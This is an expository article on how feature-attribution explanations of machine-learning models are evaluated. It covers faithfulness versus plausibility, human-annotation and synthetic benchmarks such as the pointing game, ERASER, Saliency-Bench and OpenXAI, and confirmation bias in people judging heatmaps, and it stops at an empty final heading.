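# Evaluating model explanations without ground truth, and the risk of confirmation bias in attribution benchmarks

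## What an attribution says about a model, and two ways to check it

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Given an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, a method assigns each part a number representing how much it contributed to the model's output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so, and two methods often give conflicting attributions for the same prediction. The correct attribution is almost never known, so it can't be used to choose between them. This is why evaluating explanations has become a research subject of its own.

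A model here is a function $f$ that takes an input and returns a number for each possible answer. A classifier that distinguishes 20 kinds of object returns 20 numbers, called class scores. In a neural network, a class score is usually the raw value before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The input consists of features, such as pixels or patches in an image, words in a text, columns in a table, or nodes and edges in a graph. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write an input with $d$ features as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and an attribution as a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, with one signed number per feature. A positive $\phi_i$ means that feature $i$ raised the class score, and a negative $\phi_i$ means that it lowered the score.

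When the input is an image, displaying these numbers as colours over the pixels produces a heatmap, or saliency map. The explainer is the procedure that takes a model and an input and returns the attribution. It is separate from the model, which makes the prediction. The explainer has its own assumptions and can return a wrong attribution even when the model works perfectly well.

### How explainers arrive at their numbers

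The simplest explainer computes the gradient, which measures how steeply the class score would rise or fall if each feature changed by a tiny amount. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the score is distributed over the pixels. Grad-CAM takes the coarse grids that show where a late layer of an image network detected various patterns, weights each grid by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them into one heatmap. LIME randomly switches parts of the input on and off, records the class score each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of that model are the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which gives each feature the average change in the class score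 from adding it, over all the orders in which the features could be added. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its values in the two inputs.

Several of these recipes need something to stand in for a feature that is absent. That stand-in is the replacement value, or baseline, and the choice matters more than one might expect. Sarpong and Commey give a two-feature example that fits on one line. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and take the input $(1, 1)$, so that the model's output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns feature $i$ the amount

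$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha ,$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. With $x' = (0, 0)$ the attribution comes out as $(1/2, 1/2)$: neither feature achieves anything without the other, so they split the credit. With $x' = (1, 0)$ it comes out as $(0, 1)$, because only the second feature differs from the baseline and it therefore collects everything. The plain gradient at the same point is $(1, 1)$, a third answer.

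None of the three contains a mistake. How much a feature contributed depends on what it is compared with, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. But some attributions are still better than others. Under integrated gradients, a feature that the function does not depend on receives zero whatever the baseline. An attribution that gives such a feature most of the credit is wrong about the model, and errors that large matter most in practice.

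### The horse classifier

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that measures texture in many small patches, condenses the measurements into one long vector and applies a linear rule to it. Both models were scored by average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't. Averaged over the 20 classes, the network scored 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99%. On horses, however, the network scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45%. Anyone who had only these test results would have concluded that both models had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

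On a photograph of a horse, the network's LRP heatmap lay on the animal, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely on the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues followed up the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge had collected the images automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the participants noticed the tags for many years. The tag was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but that people would not accept as a proper reason for it. Models that rely on shortcuts are called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse of around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but was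 watching its trainer's reactions.

A heatmap that highlights a copyright tag could be the product of a bad explainer, but here two edits to the pictures confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier returned "horse". The edits are much better evidence than the heatmap alone because they don't depend on LRP being right. However, the published edits cover only a few individual pictures, and the sports car stood on a green meadow, which might itself have moved the classifier some way towards "horse". The classifier probably relied on the tag in general, since heatmaps averaged over many horse pictures show the same bright corner.

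The classifier also relied on features other than the tag. Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, so the tag alone can't explain an average precision of 80%. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into clusters and found four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and wooden hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The true explanation, meaning the correct account of what the model relied on, is therefore specific to one output for one input. It is mostly the tag when a picture has one, but may be a hurdle when it doesn't.

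The network also used a shortcut, for a different class. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which the researchers had added only to make the pictures square and which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. They had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this, and found it only through the clustering.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

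Any annotator asked which part of the tagged photograph justifies the label "horse" would outline the horse and not the tag. That outline correctly identifies what makes this a picture of a horse, but it is mostly wrong about what the Fisher vector classifier uses to assign the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how reasonable or convincing it looks to a person. (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), uses "soundness" for faithfulness.) For the Fisher vector classifier, a heatmap on the tag is faithful but implausible, while a heatmap on the horse is plausible but unfaithful. For the neural network, given the same photograph, the same heatmap on the horse is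 faithful. A person looking only at the photograph and the heatmap cannot tell which of the two models made the prediction.

Plausibility also depends on who is looking. Someone who already knows about the tags would find the odd heatmap convincing. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches a person's expectations, and expectations about horses are not evidence of how a particular classifier works.

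A system's design can also separate plausibility from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which an extra component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification in words. Its sentences will read well, but nothing guarantees that they describe the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, worse than a visibly poor one, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

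### Checking against a person, checking against the model

One way to grade an explainer is to compare its output with a human target, an annotation treated as the correct answer, such as a box around an object, an outline, or a set of highlighted words. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes a very simple test of this kind, called the pointing game. The explainer scores a hit if the highest point of its heatmap lies on the annotated object and a miss otherwise, and its grade is the share of hits. Zhang and colleagues used the object boxes that come with the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs as targets.

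In the pointing game, LRP scores a miss on the tagged photograph with the Fisher vector classifier, because its heatmap peaks on the tag, outside the box, even though the classifier did rely on the tag. A crude detector of horse-like shapes would score a hit without using the classifier at all. Zhang and colleagues wanted heatmaps that locate objects, and for that purpose the box is the correct answer. But the share of hits is misleading when read as a measure of faithfulness, and an example in their own paper should make readers hesitate to read it that way. Their method's heatmap for the word "father" lay mostly on the child in the picture, and they sensibly took this as a clue to what the classifier had learned about fathers.

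The alternative is an annotation-free criterion, which scores explanations using only the model and the data. The edits to the horse picture are the simplest version. If the heatmap marks the tag, one can remove the tag and see whether the class score falls. Bach and colleagues had already done this systematically. They replaced regions with random noise in the order of their LRP scores, and the class score dropped faster than when they replaced regions in random order. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using either human judgements or human labels to test faithfulness. They describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter to the model, and one can test such claims on the model itself.

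The approaches differ in whether the standard of comparison depends on the model. A box around a horse depends only on the photograph and its label, so it stays the same if someone swaps the Fisher vector classifier for the network, retrains either one, or replaces both with random guessing. The fall in the class score after an edit depends on $f$, and it differed between the two classifiers on the same photograph. This is an advantage, but it does not guarantee that the result is correct. A patch of noise makes a picture unusual, and a model may respond to the noise as well as to the loss of what it replaced.

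Human annotations can still be useful in a study of explanations, provided that they do a different job. Bach and colleagues used the PASCAL VOC boxes to measure the classifiers. For each picture they divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it,

$$\mu = \bar R_{\text{out}} \,/\, \bar R_{\text{in}} ,$$

so that a high $\mu$ meant a model that relied heavily on the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had higher ratios than the network in general, and its ratios were especially high for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognised largely by water and sky. The measure is rough, since the box around a slanting aeroplane takes in a good deal of sky. In the pointing game, relevance outside the box counts against the explainer. Here it counted as a finding about the model, and the researchers could read it that way only because they had first tested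 the heatmaps by changing the pictures.

An auditor who accepts a plausible but unfaithful heatmap for the horse classifier will approve a model that is likely to fail on horse photos without copyright tags. Someone debugging the same model may throw away the one heatmap that shows the fault because, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, you cannot tell just by looking at a strange heatmap whether the explainer has failed or has correctly exposed a flaw in the model.

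## Why a true explanation is rarely available, and what is used in its place

Researchers cannot collect true explanations of a model the way they collect labels for photographs, by showing inputs to people and recording their answers. An annotator usually sees only the input and its correct label. For example, the models $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, which take two binary features, both return 1 for the input $(1, 1)$, but $f$ uses only the first feature and $g$ only the second. The annotator sees the same information in both cases, so whichever feature they mark, the mark is wrong for at least one of the models. More careful annotators would not help, because they would still lack information about the model.

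One answer per model is not enough either, since the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag in some pictures and on show-jumping hurdles in others. An explanation has to be a function of both the input and the model, $\phi = E(x, f)$. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, require any score for explanations to depend on both as well, and they observe that benchmarks tend to leave one out. This happens when the answer is fixed for each input whatever the model, or for each model whatever the input.

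Rawal and colleagues ran four explainers on a single output of a neural network that predicts diabetes from measurements such as blood glucose. SHAP gave body mass index a negative score and integrated gradients gave it a positive one, and nothing in the dataset shows which is right. Rawal and colleagues also cite a count of about 300 papers that proposed new explainers, of which a third offered only anecdotes as evidence and one in seven included a user study.

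### A known function can still leave the answer open

Even for a model so simple that anyone can read off what it does, different measures of a feature's contribution can disagree. Let $f$ return 1 if either feature is 1 and 0 otherwise (the logical function $x_1$ OR $x_2$), and take the input $(1, 1)$. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. But removing either feature alone from the actual input leaves the output at 1, so by that measure neither feature contributed anything.

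It helps to set this beside $x_1$ AND $x_2$, which for binary features is the same function as the product $x_1 x_2$ discussed earlier.

| Model, at input (1, 1) | Shapley values | Fall in output when one feature is removed | Output when only one feature is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 for either | 1 for either |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 for either | 0 for either |

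The two models get identical Shapley values, although under OR either feature can be removed without changing the output, and under AND neither can. Removing one feature at a time does distinguish the models, but it gives both features zero under OR, even though removing both changes the output. We know these functions completely, but the meaning of "contributed" is still undecided. Choosing one meaning for a benchmark also determines which explainers will do well on it.

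This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained models. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, studied graph neural networks, which classify a node in a network by combining information from its neighbours. They found that some predictions had several explanations with no part in common, each enough to support the prediction by itself.

The problem can arise even without redundancy. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ at the input $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1.6. The coefficients, 0.7 and 0.3, rank $x_1$ first. Multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature gives contributions of 0.7 and 0.9, which rank $x_2$ first. The coefficients measure how much the output would change if a feature rose by one unit, while the contributions divide up the 1.6 relative to an input of zeros. If a typical input is $(0, 3)$ and we compare with that instead, the contributions become 0.7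 and 0, and $x_1$ ranks first again. The coefficients also depend on convention, because if $x_2$ is a length in metres, switching to centimetres divides its coefficient by 100 without changing any prediction.

### Boxes around objects

Most benchmarks avoid these questions by taking the correct answer from outside the model, and the easiest source is an existing annotation. The pointing game, which checks where a heatmap peaks, uses the PASCAL VOC 2007 boxes and the outlines in COCO, a larger collection of more crowded photographs showing 80 kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues computed the share of hits for each kind of object and then averaged over all kinds. They had the explainer produce a heatmap for the correct label, whether or not the network would have predicted it. They also widened every target by 15 pixels to avoid penalising explainers with coarse heatmaps.

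Their results include a useful control, a "method" that always points at the centre of the picture. The table compares its accuracy in per cent with that of a few of the explainers, for two of the image networks they used, CNN-S and GoogleNet. In the difficult pictures, the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present.

| Method | PASCAL VOC, all | PASCAL VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
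|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point at the centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP on CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| LRP on GoogleNet | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient on GoogleNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' best method on GoogleNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always choosing the centre point scored almost 70% on PASCAL VOC without using a model. LRP on CNN-S scored slightly lower. When *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) repeated the pointing game, the centre point scored 69.6%, and deconvolution, an early explainer that runs a network's operations roughly in reverse, scored 67.5% on a network called VGG16. Zhang and colleagues had measured 75.5% for deconvolution on the same network, so implementation details can evidently determine whether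 an explainer scores above or below the centre point. Grad-CAM scored well above the centre point in the 2019 paper, with 86.6% on VGG16 and 90.4% on the newer ResNet50.

Anyone who reads these scores as measures of faithfulness must assume that the network recognises each object by the object itself, but that assumption can be wrong. In one of the failure cases that Zhang and colleagues published, the heatmap for a sink landed on the faucet, which they attributed to how often the two appear together. If the network had learned to detect sinks by their faucets, this heatmap was faithful but counted as a miss, like the one on the copyright tag. Critics argue that such targets reinforce people's expectations.

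### Outlines by radiologists

The same assumption carries more weight in medicine. Two radiologists outlined ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on the test images of CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Their outlines served as the correct answer for seven explainers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to establish how well a person would do. One score was the hit rate from the pointing game. The other was intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two regions share by the area that they cover together:

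$$\text{IoU}(B, A) = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B \cup A|} .$$

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its IoU was 24% below that of the comparison radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% below theirs. The radiologists were also far from perfect agreement. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

Given one X-ray with a support device, such as a pacemaker or feeding tube, and one without, the network ranked the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. Yet the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline of the device in only 36% of cases. These figures don't establish that Grad-CAM is a poor explainer. It computes its heatmap on a 14-by-14 grid and stretches it over an image some 2,000 pixels wide, so it may have been too coarse for thin tubes. Or the network may have recognised these patients by something else in the picture,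 in which case the low figure reflects a real problem with the network. Comparing the heatmaps with the outlines can't distinguish these possibilities, and both could be true.

### Highlighted words

For text, the best-known collection of human targets is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). It combines seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences, called rationales, that support the correct label. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, whether a Wikipedia passage answers a question with yes or no, and whether a medical trial found an effect. An explainer that selects passages gets credit for a passage if its IoU with a marked one, counted in words, exceeds 0.5. A second score, F1, counts individual words and combines precision (the share of selected words that people marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the explainer selected).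 Explainers that give every word a number are scored on how well they rank the marked words above the rest.

DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well annotators agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions to 0.85 on a dataset of factual claims. On the Wikipedia questions, individual annotators averaged a word-level F1 of only 0.62 against the majority vote of a group that included them. An explainer with the same F1 would be about as close to the target as a typical annotator, and a higher score would be hard to interpret.

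Part of the disagreement arises because a reader can stop marking evidence once there is enough to justify a label. In a long review, that may be a single damning sentence. If the model relied on a different damning sentence, an explainer that correctly identifies it will score lower. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for exhaustive markings on parts of some datasets, and they had to recruit doctors to mark the reports of medical trials.

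The annotators' instructions also shape the target. In one of the seven datasets, each item is a pair of sentences, and the label states whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For contradictions, the annotators had to mark at least one word in both sentences. For "neither", they could mark words only in the second. Suppose a model detected contradictions from negative words in the second sentence alone. A faithful attribution would highlight nothing in the first sentence, so it would miss every word the annotators had to mark there.

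DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the reader's markings measures plausibility. Treating it as a measure of faithfulness would require assuming that a model that gets the label right used the same passage as the reader. Their benchmark measures faithfulness separately, with a comprehensiveness score computed by removing the selected words and a sufficiency score computed by keeping only those words.

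### Yes-or-no masks and graded heatmaps

A box or an outline divides an image into inside and outside, whereas a heatmap has a value for every pixel, so computing an IoU requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as marked. Suppose a heatmap gives four equal patches the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the target consists of the first two. The same heatmap then has an IoU of 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 2/3 at 0.3, and 1/2 at 0.8. Conversely, the pointing game requires a highest point, which a yes-or-no mask lacks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* proposes a method that produces such masks, so it adds up masks of several sizes and blurs the sum to enter the method in the game.

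Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, tried to remove the mismatch by making the target graded as well. For 1,100 photographs and 400 texts, they asked ten people per item to mark what best represented the label. The more people mark a spot, the higher its value in the target. The score is the average difference between the target and the heatmap, so no threshold is needed. But they then cut each image mask to the exact shape of the object to correct for unsteady hands. If all ten annotators had considered the water important for recognising a boat, the finished target would not show it. They say that they do not intend to measure fidelity to the model, and they assume that the explanations under test are already faithful.

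By their figures, crowdworkers received $0.40 per ten-item task, so 15,000 annotations cost about $600 before fees. Annotating everyday photographs and film reviews is affordable. Annotation becomes expensive when it requires a radiologist or another doctor, and medicine is where people most want to check a model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) kept costs down in *Saliency-Bench* by reusing image regions that others had already marked. The benchmark has eight image datasets, ranging from 361 pancreas scans to 17,654 X-rays of luggage. Five use human annotations as targets. For the other three, which show pets, actions and everyday objects, they use the image's foreground as the target and describe it as a proxy for a human explanation. The target for a photograph labelled "cat" is therefore every pixel of the cat. If a network relies only on the cat's face, a perfectly faithful explainer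 will get a low IoU.

They tested six explainers on two convolutional networks, using IoU, the pointing game and an annotation-free score that adds pixels to a blank image in the order given by the heatmap. On the dataset for telling men from women, with ResNet-18, integrated gradients had the highest IoU of the six explainers (0.344) but the lowest pointing-game score (0.214) and the lowest annotation-free score (0.363). IoU and the pointing game thus gave opposite rankings for this explainer even though they use the same human annotations. Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. In Saliency-Bench, Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 hit the object in 22% of pictures from PASCAL VOC 2012, compared with the 90% on PASCAL VOC 2007 quoted above for ResNet50. Different networks and tighter targets might explain some of that gap, but surely not most of it.

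The pancreas scans show how easily the assumption about the model can fail in a benchmark. The scans with tumours came from one archive and the healthy ones from another, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce a bias. A network could separate the two groups by differences in how the hospitals made the scans, without using the tumour. IoU on this dataset was very low for every explainer, between 0.06 and 0.12 on ResNet-18. Small targets such as these tumours lower IoU, but a shortcut would also produce low scores.

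### Reasons built into graphs

With artificial data, researchers can decide what determines the label. Graph benchmarks did this early. The standard example, BA-Shapes, starts with a random network of 300 nodes and attaches 80 small "houses" to it. Each house has five nodes, with one at the top, two shoulders and two at the bottom. Extra connections, called edges, are added at random as noise. A graph neural network learns to classify every node as a top, a shoulder, a bottom or no part of a house. The explainer then scores edges by their importance for one node's classification, and the correct answer is the edges that make up that node's house.

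Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, examined both the score and the target. Papers often report the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen house edge gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen other edge. The explainer GNNExplainer reached 0.98 for shoulder nodes. If there were 6 house edges and 300 others, and 6 of the others ranked at the very top with the house edges immediately below, each house edge would outrank 294 of the 300. The ROC AUC would then be 0.98 even though the six top-ranked edges were all wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve penalises such a ranking more heavily, because it depends on how many of the top-ranked edges belong to the house. By that measure, GNNExplainer scored 0.51 for the same nodes.

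Himmelhuber and colleagues tested the target itself by feeding the trained network different fragments of the graph and recording the entropy of its output, which is low when the network strongly favours one class. If the network used the house, the house alone should give clearly lower entropy than other fragments.

| Fragment given to the network | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
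| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything that can affect the prediction | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house stands out for bottom nodes, but for top nodes it is barely better than the node by itself, and for shoulder nodes the full surroundings do slightly better. Himmelhuber and colleagues also tried smaller pieces for the left shoulder. The triangle that forms the roof, or the square below it, usually produced the right class with an entropy about as low as the whole house did. An explainer that returns only the triangle may therefore be exactly right about the network and still score lower because of the missing edges. The experiment has a weakness, since a triangle cut from its graph is an unusual input and the network may respond to it unusually. Even so, the results make it hard to treat the house as the correct explanation for every node.

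Researchers can also use knowledge of the correct explanation when setting up the test. Explainers that return graded scores need a cut-off, and researchers set it according to the known size of the motif. GNNExplainer recovered 51% of the house edges for shoulder nodes when six edges were kept, and 82% when twenty were kept. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows how many edges to keep. When Himmelhuber and colleagues ran the network on only the selected edges, its prediction changed for 19% of the nodes with GNNExplainer and for 39% with another explainer.

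Faber and colleagues set out the general case against such targets in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Agarwal, Queen and colleagues describe several problems with them in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (2022). The data may contain more than one sufficient reason for a label, and the network may have learned only one of them. A weak network may be using something else. Some targets are also so easy that picking nodes or edges at random will recover them, much as always choosing the centre does in the pointing game.

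The argument also applies to tables. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table in which the label is computed from columns A and B, but columns C and D are correlated with them. A model trained on this table can be very accurate while using only C and D. An explainer that reports C and D is then right about the model but wrong according to the benchmark.

For the case of several valid reasons, Agarwal and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their graph benchmark. They list all the acceptable explanations for an input, compare the explainer's answer $P$ with each one by IoU, and keep the best result:

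$$\text{accuracy}(P) = \max_{M \in \zeta} \frac{|P \cap M|}{|P \cup M|},$$

where $\zeta$ is the set of acceptable explanations. Their example is a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, where a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups, NH₂ or NO₂, counts as a valid reason. This protects an explainer whose model happened to learn the less obvious reason. It also gives full marks to an explainer that names the NH₂ group when the network relied entirely on NO₂, because the list describes the chemistry and not the network.

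An online catalogue of explanation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, identifies an assumption shared by human and synthetic targets, which is that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended reason. The catalogue repeats a recommendation to score explanations only where the prediction is correct and confident. This is a sensible way to exclude weak models, but it doesn't exclude models that rely on shortcuts, because shortcuts often make a model correct and confident. A synthetic target is trustworthy only if someone has verified that the trained model follows it, or has designed the data so that an accurate model must follow it.

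### Coefficients as the correct answer

OpenXAI contains one target that comes from the model itself. The benchmark has seven real tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit, income and reoffending, each with a neural network and a logistic regression. A logistic regression multiplies every column by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. OpenXAI treats these coefficients as the correct attribution for every row.

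Six scores compare an explainer's output with this list. Feature agreement is the share of the top $n$ features that the two have in common. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The remaining two scores compare the whole ordering, one pair by pair and the other through a rank correlation.

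This settles the outcome in advance for some explainers. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of coefficients, whatever the input. Converting the sum into a probability multiplies every entry by the same positive number, so the order and signs don't change. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper that proposes a competing explainer, objects that OpenXAI promotes gradient methods and LIME in this way and treats a single unchanging explanation as ideal for every row. In the earlier linear example, at $(1, 3)$, an explainer that returns the coefficients, 0.7 and 0.3, gets full marks, while one that returns the contributions, 0.7 and 0.9, gets zero for rank agreement, although both numbers are accurate.

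A linear model's coefficients give the sensitivity of its output to each column. These sensitivities are the same at every input, so an explainer that reported different ones for different inputs would be wrong. But people who ask for an explanation of one decision usually want something else. Someone refused a loan wants to know what in their own application lowered the score, and that depends on the values they entered. OpenXAI's agreement scores rank explainers by how well they measure sensitivity, so a low rank is weak evidence that an explainer is unfaithful.

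Rawal and colleagues also object that agreement scores can stay the same when a model's coefficients change greatly. They take a linear model with coefficients $(0.7, 0.3)$ and calculate the scores for every possible pair of attributions. Any attribution that gives both features positive values and ranks $x_1$ first gets the same scores. These scores do not change when they replace the coefficients with $(0.99, 0.01)$, $(0.99, 0.98)$ or $(0.02, 0.01)$, although $x_1$ has 99 times the weight of $x_2$ under $(0.99, 0.01)$ and almost exactly the same weight under $(0.99, 0.98)$. They call it absurd for a measure of explanation quality not to reflect such differences.

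The criticism of the scores is correct, but the fault lies in how they compare two lists, not in the use of coefficients. All six scores depend only on order and sign. A score that also compared magnitudes would easily separate these models, and even the existing scores would change if the coefficient of $x_2$ became larger than that of $x_1$. The scores therefore depend on the model, though crudely, whereas a box drawn around a horse does not depend on it at all. A more serious limit is that the method works only for models with coefficients that can be read directly, and those models least need an explainer. OpenXAI's neural networks have no such list of coefficients, so for them the benchmark has to rely on scores that alter the input and measure how much the output changes.

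## Confirmation bias in people who judge explanations

Developers usually start evaluating an explainer by looking at some of its heatmaps and deciding whether they make sense. Often they stop there, without running a benchmark. Psychologists were studying the errors people make in this kind of judgement long before researchers began trying to explain neural networks.

### What the term covers

Peter Wason (1960), in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. They had to discover it by proposing other triples, and he told them whether each one obeyed it. A student who suspected "numbers that go up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times, and confidently announce that rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and most students announced at least one wrong rule.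 The triple 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the suspected rule and still gets a "yes".

Raymond Nickerson's review *Confirmation Bias* (1998) uses the term broadly, for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues applies the term to crediting an explanation for matching what people expect without checking what the model used. Suppose a developer runs a new explainer on photographs of horses and the heatmaps land on the horses. Each picture seems to confirm that the explainer works, but even an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, can produce convincing pictures. A better test would be a case in which the model relied on something other than the horse, so that a heatmap highlighting the horse would be wrong.

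Belief bias is a related error in which people accept an argument's reasoning because they believe its conclusion. "All birds have lungs, sparrows have lungs, so sparrows are birds" has a true conclusion, but the same reasoning would also imply that dogs are birds. In a study of explanations, a participant who already knows the right answer may think the explanation has shown it. Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, for any reason, including a sensible assumption that the machine is usually right. Cherry-picking misleads even unbiased readers, because they never see the examples that the authors left out. Showing a random sample of explanations prevents cherry-picking but doesn't reduce confirmation bias.

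González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tried to control for participants' existing beliefs in two ways, with models of varying quality and with adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model fail. Both make it harder for participants to guess the model's answer from their own. These controls changed the paper's conclusions about which explainers worked best, so belief bias can lead to the wrong ranking of explainers as well as make them all look better than they are.

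### Believing wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) limited prior knowledge by choosing a task most people know little about, telling bird species apart. They also used ImageNet, a collection of photographs of more familiar things, and hid the class names in both cases. They recruited 950 people online for 19 studies of 50 each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for a model's prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct.

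The explanations came from Grad-CAM and from three networks that supply their own. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from training pictures.

| Explanation | Photographs | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
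| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The participants clearly had trouble spotting errors, but the study had no group that judged predictions without explanations. The researchers point out that, with the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. That is a fair reason, but without that group we can't tell how much of the 67% for Grad-CAM was due to the heatmap and how much to a habit of answering "yes". The 53.6% for ProtoPNet is close enough to half that guessing could have produced it, given how much the 50 participants differed.

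Another HIVE result counts against confirmation bias in the narrow sense. If participants had trusted heatmaps for lying on the object, they should have been more confident when a heatmap covered it well. For Grad-CAM, however, the correlation between their confidence and three measures of this coverage, including the pointing game and IoU, was close to zero. Participants may have had other expectations, or most heatmaps may have covered the object about equally well. It is therefore safer to treat HIVE as evidence that participants misplaced their trust than as evidence that they did so because the heatmaps matched their expectations.

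In a second task, participants saw explanations for four candidate classes side by side and had to pick the correct class, so a habit of saying "yes" could not help them. With Grad-CAM on birds, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right. When the prediction was wrong, which is when a user most needs a warning, they picked correctly 26.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

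For the ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues also tried telling participants the true class. Participants' accuracy with Grad-CAM fell from 51.2% to 49.2% when the model was right, and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that the class name may have drawn participants to heatmaps that covered the named object. That would be confirmation bias in the textbook's sense, but differences of two or three points are too small to be strong evidence with groups of 50.

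### Human highlights presented as a machine's

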